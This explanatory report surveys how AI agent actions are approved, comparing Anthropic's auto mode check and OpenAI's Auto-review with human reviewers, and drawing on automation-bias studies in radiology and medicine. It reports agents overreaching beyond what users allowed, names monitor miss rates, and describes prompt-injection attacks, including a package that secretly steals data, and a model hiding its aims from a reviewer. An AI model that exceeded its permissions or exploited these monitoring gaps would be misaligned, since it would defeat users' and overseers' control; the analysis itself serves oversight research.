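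According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the contents of web pages and files, which may contain planted instructions. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and tends to block. When it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's tests of that early version, the second stage reduced false stops from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but raised the share of overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases.

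A clear instruction from the user lifts most blocks. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. No instruction lifts the block on sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent switches from auto mode to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

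Claude Code's default changed to auto mode on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations using the configuration for American health-privacy law.

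### What people keep for themselves

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on such systems and verifies each call by hand. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so these examples show how people can divide work with an AI but not how often they divide it well.

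In some products, the developer decides which actions need the user's approval. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that a separate check can review consequential actions in Claude's browser panel, but Claude still asks the user before making a purchase or sharing personal data.

Letting users set permission rules in advance may not reduce the number of prompts by much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people setting standing rules for an agent chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. People do seem more willing to refuse broader requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

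### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and websites it can reach. The agent acts without review inside the sandbox. If it needs access to something outside, Auto-review sends the request to a separate Codex agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

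OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that receives more information than Anthropic's check does, including the results of the agent's earlier steps. These results give the reviewer more context, but they can also expose it to planted text. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if OpenAI's or the company's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. For these few actions, Codex in effect requires both the user and the reviewer to agree.

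In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks in three main categories. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it, and they don't regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage without leaving the sandbox.

### Dividing the work in radiology

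In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued that radiologists and AI should stop reading the same scans side by side. Rajpurkar told *Radiology Today* that this arrangement often underperforms because radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings (automation neglect).

RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes alternatives, including dividing the steps between the AI and the radiologist. An AI could prepare the patient's history from medical records before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist could interpret the scan first and the AI could then write the report. Either way, the radiologist interprets the scan without being influenced by an AI's verdict.

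The other is to divide the cases. An AI might clear normal scans and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* cites studies in which AI could pick out up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays, as almost certainly normal. When people read the rest, such systems can be at least as accurate as a human-only system, though the paper adds that more evidence is needed.

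Dividing the cases means the AI sends some patients home on its own, so no radiologist has a chance to spot a cancer it misses. A rule that lets either the radiologist or the AI flag a case keeps that safeguard. Radiologists may also worry about who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm caused by an AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

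*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* suggests that giving humans and AI separate roles may let each compensate for the other's weaknesses, because their errors only partly overlap. But Buterin gives much the same reason for having both check everything. If only one of them reads each scan, their different strengths help only when the scan goes to the right reader, which requires predicting who will be right.

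### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have turned that prediction into a method called learning to defer, in which a model learns both to answer cases and to choose which ones to hand to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall. The model should defer when

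max_*y* Pr(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) ≤ Pr(*M* = *Y* | *X* = *x*)

Here *x* is the information the model has about the case, *Y* is the right answer and *M* is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the person's is.

A model should defer to a person only when that person is more likely to be right. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to a scan being normal, and radiologists are right about 90% of similar scans. The model should defer. If it assigns only 60% to its answer on a blurred scan, but radiologists are right about just 55% of those, it should answer despite its low confidence. In a design in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, the AI decides the cases that the radiologist has marked as uncertain, which helps only if the AI is better than the radiologist on those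 cases.

The rule also affects how to train the model. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the human expert is always right on the larger group. A simple model trained to minimise its average error across both groups does badly on both. The combined system would do better if the model learned only the smaller group and deferred to the expert on the rest. A model that is less accurate overall can therefore improve the joint result, as long as it is good on the cases where the person is weak.

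The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is wrong for many of an agent's actions. Suppose a check puts the chance that a deletion is harmful at 3%, and the user, who knows whether there is a backup, would judge it correctly 95% of the time. The check's best answer, "safe", is right 97% of the time, so the formula lets the deletion run without asking. Now suppose that a harmful deletion costs 100 and a needless block costs 1:

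- Letting it run has an expected cost of 0.03 × 100 = 3.
- Blocking it has an expected cost of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97.
- Asking the user has an expected cost of 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.2, plus the cost of the interruption.

Asking is now the best choice unless the interruption adds a loss of more than about 0.77. But if the user caught only 13.6% of harmful deletions, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did with dangerous commands, asking would lead to a loss of at least 2.6, and blocking the deletion would be better. Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows for such losses, but a developer still has to know how well the person judges actions.

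That requires examples of the person's own decisions, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) looks for ways to reduce the number needed. Logs of approval prompts would be a poor source because they record what people clicked, which may be very different from what they would decide if they were trying.

Auto mode and Auto-review don't divide the work this way. Their checks screen for danger and involve the user mainly after blocks, whether or not the user would judge the action better. Anthropic's analysis suggests that people could help more by judging consent. In most of the missed overreach it examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Users know best what they meant to allow, so these are good cases to send to them, but they are hard to find without also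 bringing back many needless prompts. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### What nobody sees

One objection to any escalation system is that no person sees the actions the check wrongly passes. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in August 2026 that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test would still have run in auto mode. But he agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

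A person added to every review would find very little. If all seven denials among OpenAI's 720 requests were correct, and the AI reviewer stops 90.3% of harmful requests in real use, fewer than one harmful request would remain among the 713 it approved. A person would have to read about 950 approved requests to find one.

People can also review the result instead of each step. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and check web pages, and engineers review the finished changes. This works when someone can still reject or undo the change. It doesn't help once an agent has sent a password to a stranger, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have its check never approve such transfers.

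Willison describes an attack that might get past that category too. A software package includes instructions to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them secretly steals data. The command looks routine, so a person would probably approve it as well. Willison proposes running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage whether a person or an AI checks the commands.

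### The seller supplies the check

Anthropic sells the agent and also decides how strict its check should be. It has a commercial reason to avoid interruptions, and according to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between them than under the previous default. When auto mode launched, Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the check appeared to be another Claude model. If so, it may share some of the agent's weaknesses.

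Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so outsiders can't easily examine it. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, could measure auto mode only inside Claude Code. OpenAI has published the code and policy for Auto-review, and companies can adapt the policy.

Anthropic replies that outside firms have tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases built to find its failures. The check's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

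The second test is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because even with no automated check, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI result is better evidence that a check can help, because 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against the same model with full access and no reviewer. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

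Customers can also build the check themselves. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that sent each of the agent's pending actions to a small model, which approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. This kept the division of work but let the company using the agent decide which actions needed a person's approval. The engineer shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode.

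## Do the human and the AI miss the same errors?

Giving people and AI separate jobs makes sense if having a person review the same action as the AI adds little. That can happen because the person misses the same errors as the AI or because the person barely checks the action. These problems need different remedies, so it matters which one is occurring.

### How overlap changes the arithmetic

Let *m* be the AI's miss rate, the share of bad actions it lets through, and *n* the person's. Under a both-must-agree rule, a bad action goes ahead only if both miss it:

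Pr(both miss) = *mn* + *r*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*n*(1 − *n*))

If the two checkers were independent, the chance that both miss an action would be *mn*. The correlation *r* is positive if they tend to miss the same actions, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses an equivalent formula for radiologists and software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays.

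*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the hopeful case with the example of a researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their misses are independent, both overlook 6% of hazards. If the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.4, both overlook about 13%, which is still less than the 20% the researcher misses alone but more than twice the 6%.

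The human and the AI can miss the same errors even when neither knows the other's answer, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose four in five bad actions are easy to spot. The AI misses 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and the person misses 10% and 60%. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 0.5% of the easy ones and 24% of the hard ones, or 5.2% overall. That is more than twice the 2.4% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates of 12% and 20%.

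An AI that is good at the cases people find hard helps reduce this kind of overlap, which having the person answer first can't remove. Strigini and colleagues point out that such a tool could be very useful even if it were much weaker on most other cases.

### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 coding study provides the numbers needed to apply the formula to AI agents. Each of 1,053 paid testers encountered one planted dangerous command, and auto mode's automated check judged the same commands separately. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. None of the dangerous commands ran.

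Anthropic reports that the check alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6. With the totals of 937 and 143, the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the human and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Human approval would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

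Testers and the check missed the same commands more often than chance would predict. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the verdicts had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, instead of 6, and both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110. The correlation *r* is about 0.09. If the 1,053 trials were independent of one another, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. But because testers refused only six of the commands the check missed, their true refusal rate on those commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

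The correlation is only 0.09, but it could not have been much higher. Because the testers miss 86% of commands and the check misses 11%, *r* would reach only about 0.14 even if the testers missed every command that the check missed.

Still, inattention did more than overlapping mistakes to make the second check nearly worthless. If the human's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%, barely above the AI's own rate. People who approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands can't catch many of the AI's mistakes, however different their own mistakes are.

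The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed level. If the testers and the check missed commands independently, adding a tester would raise the check's 89% by almost two percentage points early in a session and by about half a point after 50 or more prompts.

### What inattention hides

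People who approve without reading miss easy and hard commands alike, which pulls *r* towards zero. Those who do read may still overlook much the same things as the AI, so the low correlation does not support Buterin's hope that people and models fail in distinct ways.

Suppose that only one tester in five read the planted command, and that the others always approved it. The readers would then have refused 73% of the commands that the check caught and 26% of those it missed. Among readers alone, *r* would be about 0.32. On that assumption, the pair's catch rate would change as follows:

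| | Overlap as observed | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One tester in five reads | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Every tester reads | 91.8% | 96.5% |

Getting everyone to read approval prompts would gain more than removing the overlap between the errors people miss and those the AI misses. But most of the possible improvement requires both, because the overlap limits how many extra errors people catch once they pay attention. A developer who redesigns the prompts so that users read them may find that users catch fewer extra errors than expected.

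### What the experiment leaves open

The 943 figure is calculated rather than observed, because the testers never saw the check's verdict and no rule required both to agree. In a real system where the AI goes first, people would see far fewer dangerous commands and would know that the AI had already reviewed them, which could make them less careful. They might also see fewer prompts overall, which could help them stay alert. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

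It also tested only one kind of error, a single clearly dangerous command. It included no comparable set of safe commands, so we can't work out how many good actions the pair would have blocked. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of different commands. If a few commands account for most of the check's misses, the overlap figure depends on those few.

The artificial setting may have made people look worse than they are, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

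That ratio is less than three to one, while the testers' miss rate was almost eight times the check's. The gap could be smaller because developers take more care over their own work, but the two groups of sessions may have involved different users and tasks. The figures also count harm that occurred, not dangerous actions that someone could have stopped.

### People who were looking

Attentive people can add much more. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an assistant's message was deceptive. They took the most common answer from three people as the human verdict. Without AI help, these panels were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

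Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, more than the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Two AI models' errors overlapped more. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for a human panel and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a wider gap between human-model and model-model correlations when people and four models judged 999 images of legal evidence, some of them synthetic. People's correctness correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' correctness correlated with one another's at 0.66 to 0.84.

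So a person is less likely than a second AI model to miss the same errors as the first, at least when the person is trying. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the human panels corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

In the set closest to approving an agent's actions, the panels and the AI models judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. Where the task specified the objects and actions, the panels refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 2 that the panels accepted. The reverse happened with Anthropic's testers. The panels also refused 20 unsafe tasks that Gemini accepted, while Gemini refused 8 that the panels accepted.

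If Sonnet and a panel both had to approve, the panel's veto would have stopped 48 more unsafe tasks, along with 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. That is a good tradeoff, though an agent's ordinary work contains far fewer dangerous requests than a safety test.

People's corrections don't always help when both must agree. Another set included an AI's reports about insider trading, some deceptive and some honest. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the panels recognised as honest, while the panels wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet got right. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the panels missed, and the panels caught none that Sonnet missed. The panels were better at clearing honest reports, but that doesn't help when the AI's objection is final.

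Several things favoured the people in this study. Their only task was to judge one question at a time, three of them voted on each question, and most people know what is dangerous in a kitchen. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided robot judgements, so a few careful individuals could have accounted for the result. Shi and colleagues also left out tasks on which AI was nearly perfect, since people would have little to add. One of these was finding hidden backdoors in code, where the model they used for screening scored 95.8%.

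### Blind spots built into the prompt

The human and the AI miss some of the same errors because of what they are shown. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes a standard two-part command, "make clean && make". Because the command runs instructions stored in a separate file, it deletes only the temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

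A person and an AI who both see only the command can't tell these projects apart, however differently they think. If they approve it in one, they have the same reason to approve it in the other.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that saves the state of an isolated environment before running each command in it. Caper gives an AI approver a short report of what the command did, such as which files it deleted or which connections it attempted. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the saved state. In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

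The study didn't test human approvers, but a similar report could help them too. A line saying that a command deleted the project's source code is much easier to judge than the script that did it. If both the AI and the person received the report, they would at least no longer share this blind spot.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, add correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model of organisations. They prove that requiring unanimous approval lets through more bad proposals as errors on those proposals become more correlated. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size does no better than one member.

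They also collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including checking computer programs for faults. When they asked the same model repeatedly, its errors were almost identical, so a second opinion from it added very little. No people voted, so these figures are better evidence about replacing the human with another AI than about keeping the human.

Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. This can happen when errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Take two invented checkers who each approve 90% of good actions, independently of each other. Each also approves 20% of bad actions, but almost always the same ones:

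| | Good actions | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 81% | 19% |
| Only one approves | 18% | 2% |
| Neither approves | 1% | 79% |

Two approvals multiply the odds that an action is good by 81/19, or about 4.3. A split vote multiplies them by 18/2, or 9, because bad actions that get past one checker nearly always get past the other. Compared with using one checker, requiring both to approve stops 1 more of every 100 bad actions and 9 more of every 100 good ones. An attacker who refines an action until both checkers approve it would produce this pattern, in which the checkers' errors coincide mainly on bad actions.

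Overlapping false alarms, by contrast, reduce the number of good actions the rule blocks. If the person objects only to good actions that the AI would have blocked anyway, the extra veto blocks no additional ones. The ideal partner for an AI would catch bad actions that the AI misses and object to good actions only when the AI does too.

Inattention can also make a person's approval nearly worthless as evidence that a command is safe. The testers approved 94.8% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's check had missed, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of all prompts. If people approve safe commands at about the same 97% rate, their approval of a command that the check has already passed multiplies the odds that it is safe by only about 1.02.

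People may also overestimate what agreement shows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent when the two partly overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. This mistake does more harm as the overlap grows.

### When a gain is guaranteed

A developer often doesn't know exactly how good an AI is at a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a cautious way of combining the developer's forecasts with the AI's can still reliably improve on the developer's own. This works if the AI's forecasts have at least a known minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the developer's.

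When the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a gain only if

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts, φ_H, that is error and not a response to the truth, θ. When the errors overlap more, relying on both is safe only if the AI is better or the person is worse.

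In practice the errors overlapped. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's models and found a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions about 43 social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian reduced these to 0.50 and −0.34. The latter was the only negative correlation they achieved, and in that case combining the forecasts reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

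Vetoes can't be averaged the way forecasts can, so a human's mistaken veto stops a good action even if the AI approved it. If the human and the AI tend to miss the same bad actions, the human will catch few that the AI missed but will still stop some good ones, so requiring the human's approval may bring little or no net benefit. A developer can measure this overlap before relying on the second approval by planting known bad actions among ordinary ones and recording the two verdicts separately. Until then, the developer can count only on the AI's own catch rate.

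## Does seeing the AI's verdict change the human's?

Recording the two verdicts separately shows how often they agree when neither party knows the other's answer. But people who approve an agent's actions can often tell what the AI decided. If that sways them, they will catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than the separate verdicts would suggest. Researchers have studied this mostly in clinicians, often by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

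### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

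| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap is help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than an AI in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even experts, but a poor guide to how often this happens in hospitals.

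Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

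When both must agree, the AI's misses matter more than false alarms like these. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time when the AI had flagged nothing.

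If an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, readers who catch 71% of those without seeing its prompts would bring the pair's total to about 97. Readers who see the prompts and catch 39% would bring it to about 94. On these figures, seeing the prompts removes nearly half of what the human adds. The study was small and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But it compared the same readers with and without the AI, on the kind of error that a second approval is supposed to catch.

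*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, also found that radiologists agreed with the AI more when it understated a problem, matching 73% of its under-diagnoses and 58% of its over-diagnoses. They were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so following it more often would probably have improved their results, but they would have caught fewer of its mistakes.

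### Physicians trained to expect errors

Perhaps people defer to AI because they haven't been taught how it fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

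Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed recommendations. That group saw errors in only half of its cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

Participants could choose whether to ask for advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. So making advice optional did not prevent the harm. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm, because every physician in the trial had received it.

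The medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. If a colleague's mistaken note would mislead physicians just as much, the trial shows that bad advice harms diagnosis, not that people trust machines too much.

A trial could settle this by giving some physicians the same errors labelled as a colleague's opinion, and others no advice at all. If the errors did as much harm when attributed to a colleague as to ChatGPT, the harm would not be due to the advice coming from an AI. The physicians without advice would provide the baseline that is missing now. The 84.9% includes whatever help good recommendations gave, so the flawed ones may have made physicians do worse than they would have alone, or may only have failed to help them.

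In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians each reviewed eight chest X-rays that came with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some physicians saw them labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from an experienced radiologist. Every physician received two wrong suggestions. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among other doctors, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI, but they followed it just as much.

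The label may matter in other conditions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up in which all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI.

So the objection is probably right about the cause, but that doesn't help supporters of a second approval. Someone who can be swayed by any confident opinion is not an independent check on an AI. Replacing the AI with a second person wouldn't solve the problem either if the approver could still see that person's signature.

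Gaube and colleagues also report that individuals varied widely: 28% of radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. But two wrong suggestions per person are too few for an employer to reliably identify approvers who resist bad advice. Even if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, about 25% would have rejected both and 25% neither.

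In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI-assisted data analysis and found that some studies reported automation bias while others reported little or none. They attribute the disagreement to differences in tasks and users, which researchers often describe poorly.

### Checking figures for "the AI"

Outside medicine, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each person saw ten figures, and the researchers scored their answers on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

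People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the task's definitions, even though every screen showed the rules. A wrong answer that matches a number in the table looks correct unless the checker asks whether it is the right kind of number. An agent's action can pass a quick look in the same way, for instance when it pays the right company from the wrong account.

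Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, missing more errors but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly cancelled out, with 68% of answers correct when people had to supply the figure and 66% when they didn't. Missed errors matter more for a second approval, because its purpose is to catch them. An approval prompt that needs one click to approve but a written reason to refuse also makes refusing more work than approving. Asking for a short reason either way might fix this, but every approval would take more work.

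The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured in 1,230 of the participants at least a week earlier. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment shows that the design of the form and the choice of reviewer affect how well people check. It can't show how much the AI's answer changed people's judgement, because nobody worked without suggestions.

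### Rewards and early mistakes

Beck and colleagues tried two other ways to make people more careful. In one, they offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this had no consistent effect. A larger bonus might have worked, but the participants may already have been doing their best, and motivation doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the definitions.

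The researchers also made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how well people judged the remaining seven, although three early errors should make people more careful if a good start makes them less so. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few planted errors will keep approvers alert, but planted errors may work better when people learn which ones they missed, which the experiment didn't test.

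### Explanations

An AI could also explain its verdict, so that the person can check the reasoning instead of trusting the answer. The largest test of this is in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI judged 10 of the 12 correctly. Participants saw its answer either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images, or a written argument from a language model.

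The written argument increased the AI's influence whether or not the AI was right:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written argument | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the written argument was based on the fact that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so the argument would sound convincing to someone who didn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

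Overall, people did best with the written argument because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, the argument raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That is a good reason to include the argument when the AI only advises, but not when the human's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

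Xu and colleagues found that 153 primary care physicians were much harder to mislead. Their task was more difficult, since they had to name the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Written arguments also helped the physicians' confidence match whether they were right.

The physicians' resistance may be less impressive than it sounds. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. Many users who approve an agent's commands are closer in expertise to the lay participants than to the physicians.

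Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists given a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

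But asking GPT-4 for different explanations also changed its diagnoses:

| Kind of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points |
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points |

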